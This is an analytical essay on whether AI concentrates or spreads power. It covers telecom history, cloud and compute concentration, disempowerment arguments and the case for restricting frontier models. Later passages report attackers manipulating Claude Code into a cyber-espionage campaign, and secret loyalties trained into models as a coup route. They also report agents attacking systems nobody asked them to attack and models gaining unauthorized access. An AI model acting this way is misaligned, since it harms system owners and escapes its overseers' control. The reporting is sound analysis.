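In *The Master Switch* (2010), Wu turned the argument into a pattern he called the Cycle, in which information industries swing between open and closed. By his account, the telephone, radio and film all passed from hobbyists and small firms to a monopoly or a cartel. Radio is the most appealing case, since clubs, churches and schools ran their own stations in the 1920s. The telephone is a better test because its history is longer.

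Harvard Law School's *Tim Wu looks at the rise and fall of information empires* reports Wu's account that telephone companies were among the hot start-ups of the 1900s until AT&T built a monopoly that lasted almost 70 years. This is accurate but incomplete, because the telephone business began as a legal monopoly, which Alexander Graham Bell's company held through his patents until 1893 and 1894. Thousands of independent companies and farmers' cooperatives then entered the business, and by 1907 they ran about half of the country's telephones.

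AT&T, which owned the Bell companies, generally refused to connect its rivals to its long-distance lines, and it bought many of those rivals. In 1913, facing antitrust action, it agreed to connect independent phone companies and to limit its purchases. In 1921 Congress let telephone companies merge with little risk of antitrust suits, and competition largely ended. According to Lee in *The Cycle that Wasn’t*, competition returned decades later, when regulators let a start-up called MCI sell long-distance calls over microwave radio and the government broke up AT&T in 1984. Film and television also became more open from the 1960s onward, which makes Lee doubt there is a cycle at all.

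The telephone went from closed to open, then to closed, then to open again. This fits a swing between the two, but not a natural path from hobby to monopoly. Government action also mattered at nearly every turn, from granting the patents to breaking up AT&T. AT&T's main tactic against rivals was refusing to connect them to its network, which could ruin them because a telephone that cannot call most other telephones is nearly useless. This tactic has no close equivalent in AI, since a language model is just as useful to its owner if nobody else has it. The telephone is therefore poor evidence that AI will end up in a few hands, though that could still happen because training is expensive.

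In *Manichean World Tim Wu* (The American Prospect, 2011), Paul Starr objected that the histories Wu chose were selective and lacked international comparison. In Germany the post office ran the telephone from the start, so the industry had no open stage. English printing moved in the opposite direction, from strict licensing to relative freedom after 1695. Milton Mueller, reviewing *The Master Switch* in 2011, praised the storytelling but found the analysis too thin for a history of that scope. A theory of cycles that gives no length for each stage can fit almost any case, because an industry that is still open may close later. Testing it properly would require listing the information industries of many countries before looking at how they turned out.

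### Openings that lasted

Kerr makes a similar complaint about Goldsmith and Wu. He agrees that governments can enforce law online, but notes that many of their examples involve corporations, which are easy to find and have money to lose. He offers nine examples in which enforcement fell short. The United States was charging only about a hundred people a year with computer hacking, although outsiders frequently attacked every connected machine. The man who released the Love Bug virus in 2000 never faced charges for the billions of dollars of damage it did, because the Philippines had no suitable law. Illegal online gambling sites were taking in about $6 billion from Americans.

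Sometimes the state had the means to control the internet, but a court stopped it. The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to send minors "indecent" material online, or to display "patently offensive" material where they could see it. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the US Supreme Court struck down these rules. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that they were vague and would suppress much speech that adults had a right to. He also rejected the comparison with broadcasting, where the small number of frequencies had helped justify tighter rules. Adults in the United States have published and read such material online ever since.

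But part of the Court's reasoning rested on the technology of the time, when most website owners had no affordable way to check a visitor's age. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who dissented in part, cited Lessig and observed that programmers could build online barriers that screened people by identity. By 2025 they had built them, and in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* the Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify that their visitors are adults. *Reno* still protects most online speech, but governments now have more room to restrict it, for the reason Lessig gave.

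Section 230, another part of the 1996 Act, survived. It bars US courts from treating a website or internet provider as the publisher of something another person posted. Without it, a company that carried millions of posts would have had to check them all or risk being sued over any of them. Congress had in effect given up much of its power over intermediaries. It left some exceptions, including copyright, where intermediaries could still be held liable for what their users shared. Record companies sued Napster, a file-sharing service that kept a central directory, and forced it to close.

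A government can therefore exert control through intermediaries, but it may choose not to. Section 230 also protects companies when they remove material they find objectionable, so it left much of the power over online speech with a few large platforms. It probably protects AI companies less, because it covers information that someone else provided, and a chatbot generates its own answers.

### The companies that AI passes through

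ChatGPT's first serious conflict with a national regulator went much like the Yahoo case. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked visitors from Italy and restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. People with a VPN could get around the block, but the authority's order to one company had changed what most Italians could use.

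Companies other than the model's developer can also cut someone off. The table shows which kind of access (use, alteration or possession) each company can cut off.

| Intermediary | Access it can cut | What it cannot reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Use of their closed models, and any alteration they offer; possession, by not publishing the weights | Copies of weights they have already published |
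| Cloud hosts, such as Amazon and Microsoft | Use and alteration of any model on their machines, including open-weight ones | Models on the customer's own hardware |
| Model repositories, such as Hugging Face | New possession, by removing a download | Existing copies, and copies on other sites |
| App stores run by Apple and Google | Use through an app, including apps that run a model on the phone | Use through a browser |
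| Payment firms, such as Visa and Stripe | Paid use, and rented computing power | Free services and downloads |
| Internet providers | Use of remote services, and new downloads | Models that already run offline |

These companies can act without a government order. In January 2021 Apple and Google removed the social network Parler from their app stores and Amazon stopped hosting it, after Parler's users posted calls for violence around the attack on the US Capitol. Parler was offline for about a month. A small AI company that rents its computers and reaches its customers through an app could be forced offline in the same way, even if it owned its model.

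Nearly all of this power is over use. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an offensive message board, but existing copies kept working. Lessig had made a similar point about software: "Regulable code is closed code." His example was a French request in 1996 that Netscape weaken its browser's security so that the government could read encrypted transactions. Even if Netscape had agreed, he argued, anyone could have written a replacement for the weakened part, because the browser's code was open. Similarly, a government could order a developer to make its next open-weight model refuse certain requests, but users could keep the old model or train the refusals out of the new one.

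Most people would not do this themselves. Lessig admits that the average user can't rewrite open software any more than closed software. The difference, he says, is that open software has a community of programmers who are able and allowed to rewrite it for everyone else. Open-weight models have such a community too, but its work reaches ordinary people through repositories, cloud hosts and app stores, which all comply with government orders.

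The makers of computers and phones could go further. Lessig worried about "trusted computing", a design in which a machine runs only programs signed by an approved authority. If a machine applied this rule to AI models, its owner could not run a downloaded model without approval. Most personal computers do not work this way, but iPhones come fairly close. The kind of machine people prefer, which Zittrain asked about, therefore also affects how useful a published model is to them.

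How much control a government needs depends on what it wants to achieve. Kerr observes that law works best online when it targets businesses and can tolerate some evasion, and worst when it targets determined wrongdoers and needs nearly everyone to comply. A government that wants chatbots to follow its privacy law can mostly succeed by instructing a handful of companies, because most people will use whatever those companies offer. The same instructions will do very little to keep a published model away from the few people most determined to misuse it.

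## The case that AI concentrates power even when anyone can use it

A few people could end up with most of the power that AI brings even if everyone kept access to a chatbot, its price fell, and its answers improved every year. Someone who can ask a model for help with a letter has much less power than someone who owns the data center or can set ten thousand copies of the model to work on one problem. Some writers also worry that, in the longer term, governments and employers will stop listening to people whose work they no longer need.

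### A share of someone else's computer

In *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk given two months after his essay, Karpathy (2025) compared the state of AI to computing in the 1960s. A large computer then cost more than most organizations could afford, and users shared one central machine through terminals that did almost no computing themselves, an arrangement known as time-sharing. Karpathy thought language models had brought this arrangement back. The computers that run the best models are expensive, so they sit in data centers and users share them. He said that "the personal computing revolution hasn't happened yet" because it was not economical. He also repeated that AI was in the hands of all of us, which is true in the sense that anyone can use it, but users don't own the computers that run the best models.

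Sharing a server is cheaper because each reading of the model's weights can serve many users. To produce each token, or word fragment, a computer has to read the weights from memory, and with a single user this takes most of the time. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, so a server that reads 7,000 gigabytes a second can read the whole model 50 times a second and give one user about 50 tokens a second. If 50 people send requests at once, the server can use each reading for all of them and produce about 2,500 tokens a second at little extra cost. Someone who buys the same server for private use pays for the whole machine and gets a fiftieth of the output.

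The internet of the 1990s had the opposite economics, because its users already owned the computers and the network only had to connect them. The public part of that network was also cheap. Leiner, Cerf and colleagues put the cost of the NSFNET program at $200 million from 1986 to 1995. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made over $210 billion in capital investments, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is about $95 million an hour, or the equivalent of the entire NSFNET budget roughly every two hours. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because it ignores inflation, universities and companies paid for much of the early internet, and Amazon's figure includes warehouses, but the difference is still enormous. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026.

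Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that five companies (those four and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, or compute, at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Internet access was far less concentrated in 2000. Epoch's exact figures are uncertain because its data do not cover every owner and it has to convert different chips into a common unit, the H100, a data-center chip made by Nvidia.

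The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that train the models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies. The estimates below are for December 2025 and come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | Compute used, in H100 equivalents | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
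| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

These figures imply, as a rough estimate, that OpenAI's staff have far more compute per person than its users. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between serving customers and research. With 800 million weekly users, the customers' half comes to about one H100 for every 900 people. If 5,000 employees directed the other half (a round number, for illustration), each had about 170 chips, or around 160,000 times as much as a user. The true ratio could be quite different, because users do not all send messages at the same moment and OpenAI also serves businesses from the customers' half. But the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of many thousands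 for the two groups to have equal compute per person.

One reply is that AI developers compete with each other. The largest of the five developers used less than three times as much compute as the smallest. Karpathy compared them to electricity companies, except that customers can switch AI providers through a menu, because a second provider doesn't need a second set of wires. This is a good reason to expect that no single developer will be able to charge whatever it likes.

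Competition among AI developers may not spread power to the public. Competing companies may still want the same things from governments, such as cheap electricity or light regulation. They also depend on one another. Google sells compute to Anthropic while competing with it, and SpaceX rents some of its data-center capacity to both. Although customers have several developers to choose from, those developers can choose among only a few owners of very large data centers.

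The other reply is that the mainframe era ended. In 1961 the computer scientist John McCarthy suggested that computing might become a public utility like the telephone, but cheap microprocessors put computers in people's homes instead. AI may move onto home computers too, since the best open-weight models that fit on a consumer graphics card have trailed the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025).

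But data centers are growing quickly too. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Someone who bought a personal computer in 1985 could write letters and keep accounts without a mainframe. Whether AI running on a home computer will be enough in the same way depends on how much more the AI in data centers can do.

### What a larger budget buys

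Karpathy's argument holds only while money cannot buy much better AI. When he wrote, ChatGPT Pro had been on sale for $200 a month since December 2024, ten times the price of the ordinary paid plan. Few people needed its main attraction, a mode that computed for longer on hard problems.

Money can buy more AI use than monthly plans offer, however. The plans have usage limits, but businesses can instead pay by the token and buy as many tokens as the developer will supply. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol when it announced the model in June 2026. OpenAI also added two modes, "max" and "ultra", that let customers spend more on the same question by having the model reason for longer and coordinate agents.

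At that price, $20 buys about 670,000 tokens, or roughly half a million words, ignoring the smaller charge for text sent in. $20 million buys a million times as many, about 670 billion tokens. The larger budget is an advantage only if the extra tokens help.

Suppose first that extra tokens stop helping after some point. A guesthouse owner asks a model whether a supplier's contract is fair, and it reaches its best answer after 20,000 tokens, which cost 60 cents. A hotel chain that spends $60,000 on the same question gets the same answer. At 60 cents a question, $20 buys the owner 33 answers and $20 million buys the chain 33 million. The chain can apply AI to far more contracts, but it has no advantage on any one of them. This is close to the world Karpathy described in April 2025.

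Now suppose the extra tokens keep helping. The simplest case is a problem that the model can attempt many times, with each attempt separate and its success checked by computer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table compares an easy problem, where p is one in two, with a hard one, where p is one in 10,000, assuming each attempt costs $20.

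| Spending | Attempts | Chance of solving the easy problem | Chance of solving the hard problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 | 1 | 50% | 0.01% |
| $2,000 | 100 | Almost 100% | 1% |
| $200,000 | 10,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |
| $20 million | 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

On the easy problem, anyone who can afford a few attempts does about as well as the richest buyer. On the hard problem, the small buyer has almost no chance and the large buyer is nearly certain to succeed, even though both use the same model.

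The benefit of extra computing depends largely on whether a computer can check the results. It can verify a formal proof or test whether a break-in method works, but it can't reliably pick the most persuasive of a million speeches. Many tasks probably fall somewhere between these two. In the results OpenAI published for its o1 model in 2024, accuracy on a mathematics contest rose by roughly the same amount each time computing time increased by the same factor. A million-fold increase is six tenfold steps. If each step added 5 percentage points, a buyer spending $20 million would score 30 points higher than one spending $20, which would decide a contest but hardly matter for writing an email.

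A very large effort has paid off in at least one case. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with about 10,000 agents that worked for 88 hours (Live Science, 2026, *Why would you ruin your career?*). That is about 100 years of continuous work for a single agent, more than anyone could have bought on a $20 plan. The result doesn't show how many agents OpenAI needed, or how much of the success came from a better model or a good choice of method, but it makes it hard to argue that extra tokens never help.

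The public cannot buy access to some AI models at any price. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company mostly gave the model a single prompt for each problem. In this case OpenAI's advantage came more from having the model than from running many agents.

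Internal use matters most when the work is AI research. A developer that can use its newest model for six months before releasing it to customers may have a better one by the release date. The size of this advantage depends on how much such models speed up research, which outsiders can't easily measure.

### Falling prices

The usual answer to worries about budgets is that AI keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI found that the price per token at a given level of performance fell at least tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the drop varied widely by task. It estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level.

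If prices fall ninefold each year, work that costs $20 million today would cost $20 in a little over six years. If they fall 900-fold each year, it would take about two years. The fastest rates may well not last, but even at the slow rate, ordinary people could buy within a decade what only a large company can buy now. Falling prices keep moving problems from the table's hard column to its easy one.

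The buyer with $20 million will still have a million times as much to spend, and how much this matters depends on the task. If the guesthouse owner wants to read a letter in Portuguese, it makes no difference what anyone else can afford. If the owner is suing a hotel chain, cheaper tokens help both sides, and the chain can use its savings to look for more arguments. Falling prices are a very good reply for tasks where people want a certain standard of help, but a much weaker one for lawsuits, financial trading, computer attacks and elections, where the result depends on doing better than an opponent.

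Prices may also fall more slowly than they have. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with about 6 times in 2023. Demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to estimates by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla summarized in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If that continues, providers will have to raise prices or ration the best models, and they are likely to serve customers with large long-term contracts first.

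Something similar happened on the web, where anyone could publish almost for free but few found an audience. In *The Myth of Digital Democracy* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Hindman examined nearly three million web pages on politics and found that a handful of sites received most of the links. Search engines ranked sites partly by links, so popular sites became easier to find and grew more popular. The most-read political bloggers were mostly highly educated white men, many from elite universities.

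The comparison with AI is limited, because chatbots have no direct equivalent of links and rankings. But in both cases, once everyone has a cheap tool, who gets ahead depends on what is still scarce. If everyone can produce a competent business plan, the advantage goes to people who already have capital, customers or a well-known name.

### Rulers and employers who need fewer people

Both arguments so far are about who has more AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, are more concerned with what happens when institutions can replace the people they now depend on. They argue that institutions serve people partly because of deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. They think the second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

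Companies make what ordinary people want because ordinary people have wages to spend. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach households unless governments redistributed it, and companies would have less reason to cater to them.

Governments also depend on people for taxes and soldiers. A government that taxes wages has a reason to keep its workers educated and healthy, and one that relies on human police and soldiers has to worry that they will refuse an order or let a revolt succeed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken both constraints by shifting the tax base to AI companies and by automating surveillance and force. This could happen without anyone planning it, because companies and countries adopt AI to keep up with their rivals.

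Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series. They compare a future AI economy to a rentier state, a country that gets most of its income from a resource such as oil. Its government can fund itself without a productive population, so it has little financial reason to build schools. They expect AI to have a stronger effect, because an oil state still needs some people to run it and will eventually run out of oil.

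Their own examples show this is a tendency with large exceptions. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Norway has done better than either, and its oil fund holds over $300,000 per citizen.

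Drago and Laine say Norway did well because it was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil. To explain Oman, they cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that rulers build welfare states when they fear revolt. Norway's example is encouraging for countries that already have strong institutions, but Oman's is less encouraging because a government with automated surveillance and armed drones would have less to fear from a revolt.

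Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, and some of them, such as soldiers ordered to fire, may refuse. AI could remove that obstacle in several ways. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. Someone inside a developer might train a secret loyalty into models that the army later buys. Or a small group might have far better AI than anyone else and use it to plan the takeover. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, that outsiders inspect models for hidden loyalties, and that more than one group have access to the strongest systems. Public access to cheap chatbots would do little to prevent any of these scenarios.

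In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, imagines AI so capable that a single company could run "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He ranks authoritarian governments as the larger threat but calls AI companies "the next tier of risk" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He reasons that these companies control large data centers, train the best models, know the most about using them, and talk to tens or hundreds of millions of people every day. He writes that they could use their products to brainwash those users.

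Anthropic benefits if customers believe that AI is this powerful, and rules for AI companies might burden its smaller competitors more. Still, a chief executive rarely names his own kind of company as a threat to the public. The part of Amodei's list about data centers fits Google better than Anthropic, which rents nearly all of its computers. The companies that rent them out could in principle cut Anthropic off, so its power is less secure than the list suggests.

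The argument about dependence needs stronger assumptions than the arguments about ownership and budgets do. It assumes that AI and robots can do nearly all useful work at lower cost than people, and that governments respond mainly to financial incentives. If it is right, the share of national income that goes to workers should fall well below 60%, and governments should come to rely less on taxing their citizens. On taxation, Drago and Laine point to corporate taxes, which brought in 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. If neither figure changes much while AI becomes far more capable, their argument will look considerably weaker.

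### Whether people can organize in time

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that this story treats people as onlookers. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe the forces that push toward disempowerment but few that counteract it. Large technological changes have often provoked organized resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička expects resistance to AI to be better organized, because many of the people whose jobs are at risk are skilled professionals. He also expects different outcomes in the United States, Europe and China because their institutions differ so much.

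Jedlička is right that a slide without conflict is unlikely, but some of his examples support the opposing view. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect. In 2023 the Hollywood screenwriters' union went on strike and won limits on how studios could use AI, but the strike worked because the studios still needed writers. If studios could make good films without them, a strike would cost the studios nothing. Workers' resistance is therefore most effective before employers can replace them.

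Votes do not lose their force in the same way. Retired people supply little labor, but rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, partly because they vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that workers support pensions because they expect to retire themselves, and that workers won many of these rights while employers needed them. Even so, the example shows that a democracy can look after a large group for decades without needing its work. This is some reason for optimism about countries with secure elections, though not about autocracies.

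AI could also help people organize. A tenants' group that can't afford a lawyer can ask a chatbot to explain a lease, translate its leaflets into several languages and search a city budget for the money it wants. Drago and Laine discuss the broader hope that AI will let large groups coordinate well enough to escape the pressure of competition. They find this prospect attractive but doubt it will arrive in time, because they expect AI to replace workers before institutions learn to use it for coordination.

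The internet raised similar hopes, and in *The Net Delusion* (2011) the writer Evgeny Morozov described how governments used it too. After Iran's disputed election in 2009, Western commentators credited Twitter with helping the protesters. The Iranian authorities collected photographs of the protests from the web, published them with faces marked, and asked the public to identify the people shown. Other governments paid bloggers to praise them. Morozov argued that the state can use the same tools to watch the people organizing against it, and usually has more staff than they do.

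But a shortage of staff also limited the state, because someone had to look through the photographs and read the messages. AI gives the tenants' group a better assistant, but it lets a government that can pay for the tokens read every message in the country, which no government had enough staff to do before. Encryption and legal limits on surveillance would still restrict what the government could see.

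Drago and Laine don't think the outcome is fixed, and their remedy is to choose which technologies to build. They borrow an example from research on ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so the small elite who had bronze weapons dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power and wealth then spread more widely. They want AI that keeps ordinary people useful and able to compete with established companies, and they don't want any single company or government to monopolize the most capable systems. So far, AI resembles both metals. A passable model runs on a home computer, but Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, one of the largest, at $35 billion.

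## The case for limiting access to the most capable models

Drago and Laine want many people to have the most capable AI because they fear what a few people could do if only they had it. Dario Amodei shares that fear, but he also worries that, with wide access, one person with a capable enough model could do enormous harm. In June 2026 he asked the US government to take the power to block a model's release.

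Supporters of limits argue that some AI capabilities let one person do damage that used to take a skilled team. They say defenders should have these capabilities before attackers do, so that they have time to repair weak points. A developer that publishes a model's weights also can't take them back if publishing turns out to be a mistake, which is why some people who are happy for anyone to use a model through an app still object to publishing its weights.

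### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a few coherent paragraphs, and withheld the full version. Amodei, then at OpenAI, co-wrote the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which listed the uses that worried the company, such as misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam.

OpenAI said that some researchers could already reproduce its results, but that withholding GPT-2 would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to do. In May it named this approach staged release. For GPT-2, this meant publishing larger and larger versions and pausing after each to study the effects. The sizes below come from OpenAI's updates.

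| Month in 2019 | Largest version published | Share of the full model's weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million weights | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had built their own copies of GPT-2. When it published the full model in November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although one of its research partners had shown that extremists could train the model to write propaganda.

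The lack of misuse could mean that the delay worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The second explanation is more likely, since several groups already had copies and the model's writing was too unreliable to be much use to a propagandist. EFF, the digital-rights group that Barlow co-founded, warned against hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them, but it did not say whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model.

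OpenAI considered the experiment a success and, according to MIT Technology Review, concluded that staged release and research partnerships were worth repeating. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained that the pauses were meant to allow time to analyze risks and benefits as the models grew. None of this was an argument for permanently keeping a model from the public.

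### From information to action

The misuses OpenAI feared in 2019 all involved generated text, so the comparison with the 1990s internet still fitted. The web gave people information and a way to publish. A web page could explain how to break into a computer, but most readers lacked the skill or patience to do it, whereas an AI agent can do the work itself.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how attackers used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the attacks in September 2025, and a small number succeeded. The company was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important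 decisions in each campaign. The AI also made mistakes, such as inventing login details and presenting public information as secret.

The attackers tricked a closed model into helping them, so keeping a model closed does not by itself prevent misuse. But Anthropic was able to ban the accounts and warn the targets, and it could have done neither if the attackers had run a downloaded model on their own machines.

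This attack is weaker evidence that AI gives dangerous powers to people who had none, because a government already has skilled hackers and AI mostly saved them labor. Anthropic's claim that less experienced groups could now attempt attacks on this scale is a prediction. The company is also the only source for most details of the attack.

Some software in the 1990s could also act. In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema published SATAN, a free program that searched networks for weaknesses, despite warnings that it would help intruders. The wave of break-ins some people predicted did not follow, and administrators used the program to find their own mistakes. However, SATAN looked only for problems that Farmer and Venema already knew about, whereas by 2026 AI models could find new ones.

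### What Mythos Preview could do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Only selected organizations, mostly ones that build or maintain important software, would get access. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model had found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance and had also worked out how to exploit many of them.

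By comparison, Anthropic's best public model at the time had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

Anthropic acknowledged that over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired on the day of the announcement. This is the best single fact in favor of a delay, because anyone with the same model could have searched for the same flaws. It also meant that outsiders could not check most of Anthropic's claims. For many of the flaws, the company published a digital fingerprint of its findings so that people could later confirm that it had known the details in April.

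The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in 3 of its 10 attempts. The institute estimates that the same attack would take a person 20 hours. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system.

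On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Axios reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model, also for a small group of companies. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 improved on the institute's tests much faster than the institute had forecast, and a later version of Mythos passed all of its attack simulations.

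### What Amodei asked for

Until 2026, Anthropic mainly supported laws requiring AI companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the important ones. He argues that Mythos Preview ended that uncertainty, at least for computer security, and he expects biological risks to follow.

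His proposal resembles US aircraft regulation. An outside body would test every model trained above a compute threshold to see whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or automate AI research in ways that would increase those other risks. The government could block or reverse the release of any model that failed, but only on those grounds and with protections against political favoritism. Developers would also have to protect their models' weights from theft.

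Amodei objects to the instinct to treat AI as an export to spread around the world, which he traces to the internet and telecommunications. He thinks AI will matter to military power at least as much as nuclear weapons do. This claim is about countries and does not by itself show that a guesthouse owner should have a weaker model than a bank.

Elsewhere in the essay, though, Amodei proposes that anyone facing adverse government action, such as a prosecution, should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government may use against them. If prosecutors used a restricted model, the defendant would be entitled to one at least as good. So even Amodei doesn't think that only governments and a few companies should have the best models.

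In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) moved from who may use a model to how fast anyone should build the next one. His two reasons were that AI was speeding up AI research and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet. In July, Anthropic had also reported three incidents in which its own models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

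In 2023 some people called for a pause in AI development. Amodei thinks this made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he still rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, but proposed legal speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

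Keeping a model from the public does not stop agents from misbehaving inside the company that built them. Slower development might help, but it could also narrow the gap between the best models and the ones people can download, unless the developers of open-weight models slowed down too.

### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, an AI-aided search for flaws led to an emergency. On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than website owners could install the fixes. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organizations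 that temporarily limited access to their sites.

The next day, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to use the flaws. German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked yet. The US cybersecurity agency confirmed successful attacks on 26 October, but *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) found that the feared mass attacks had not happened.

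Later reports described serious but limited damage. Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026) reported on 29 October that one security firm had seen at least six successful attacks. A second firm blamed a Chinese group for a break-in at servers affiliated with the US government. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) described that attack as AI-assisted. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reported that attackers also stole password data from a European government body, with signs that they had used AI agents. On 3 December Irei asked whether the security industry had overreacted, which suggests that mass attacks had not followed.

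This looks like a modest success for defenders. They found the flaws first, and one pair of fixes was available to every website. The case supports wide access if anyone could buy the models the auditors used, but it supports giving defenders a head start if the developers reserved those models for vetted researchers.

The early leak also suggests that delaying publication of a flaw's details can matter more than delaying a model's release. Long before AI could find flaws, security researchers kept such details private until a fix was ready, and this practice leaves everyone free to use any model.

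### Resilience as the alternative

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case against limits in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They call attempts to keep powerful models from most people "nonproliferation" and prefer resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand misuse and recover from it.

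One of their reasons is that a model often lacks the information to determine what its output is for. A persuasive email might be ordinary marketing or part of a fraud, and only the person sending it knows which. They would therefore put defenses where attacks arrive, such as in email filters and web browsers. They also think nonproliferation will fail because the knowledge needed to build models is widespread and the cost keeps falling. Until then, they argue, it makes society more fragile by making everyone depend on a few companies that attackers can target.

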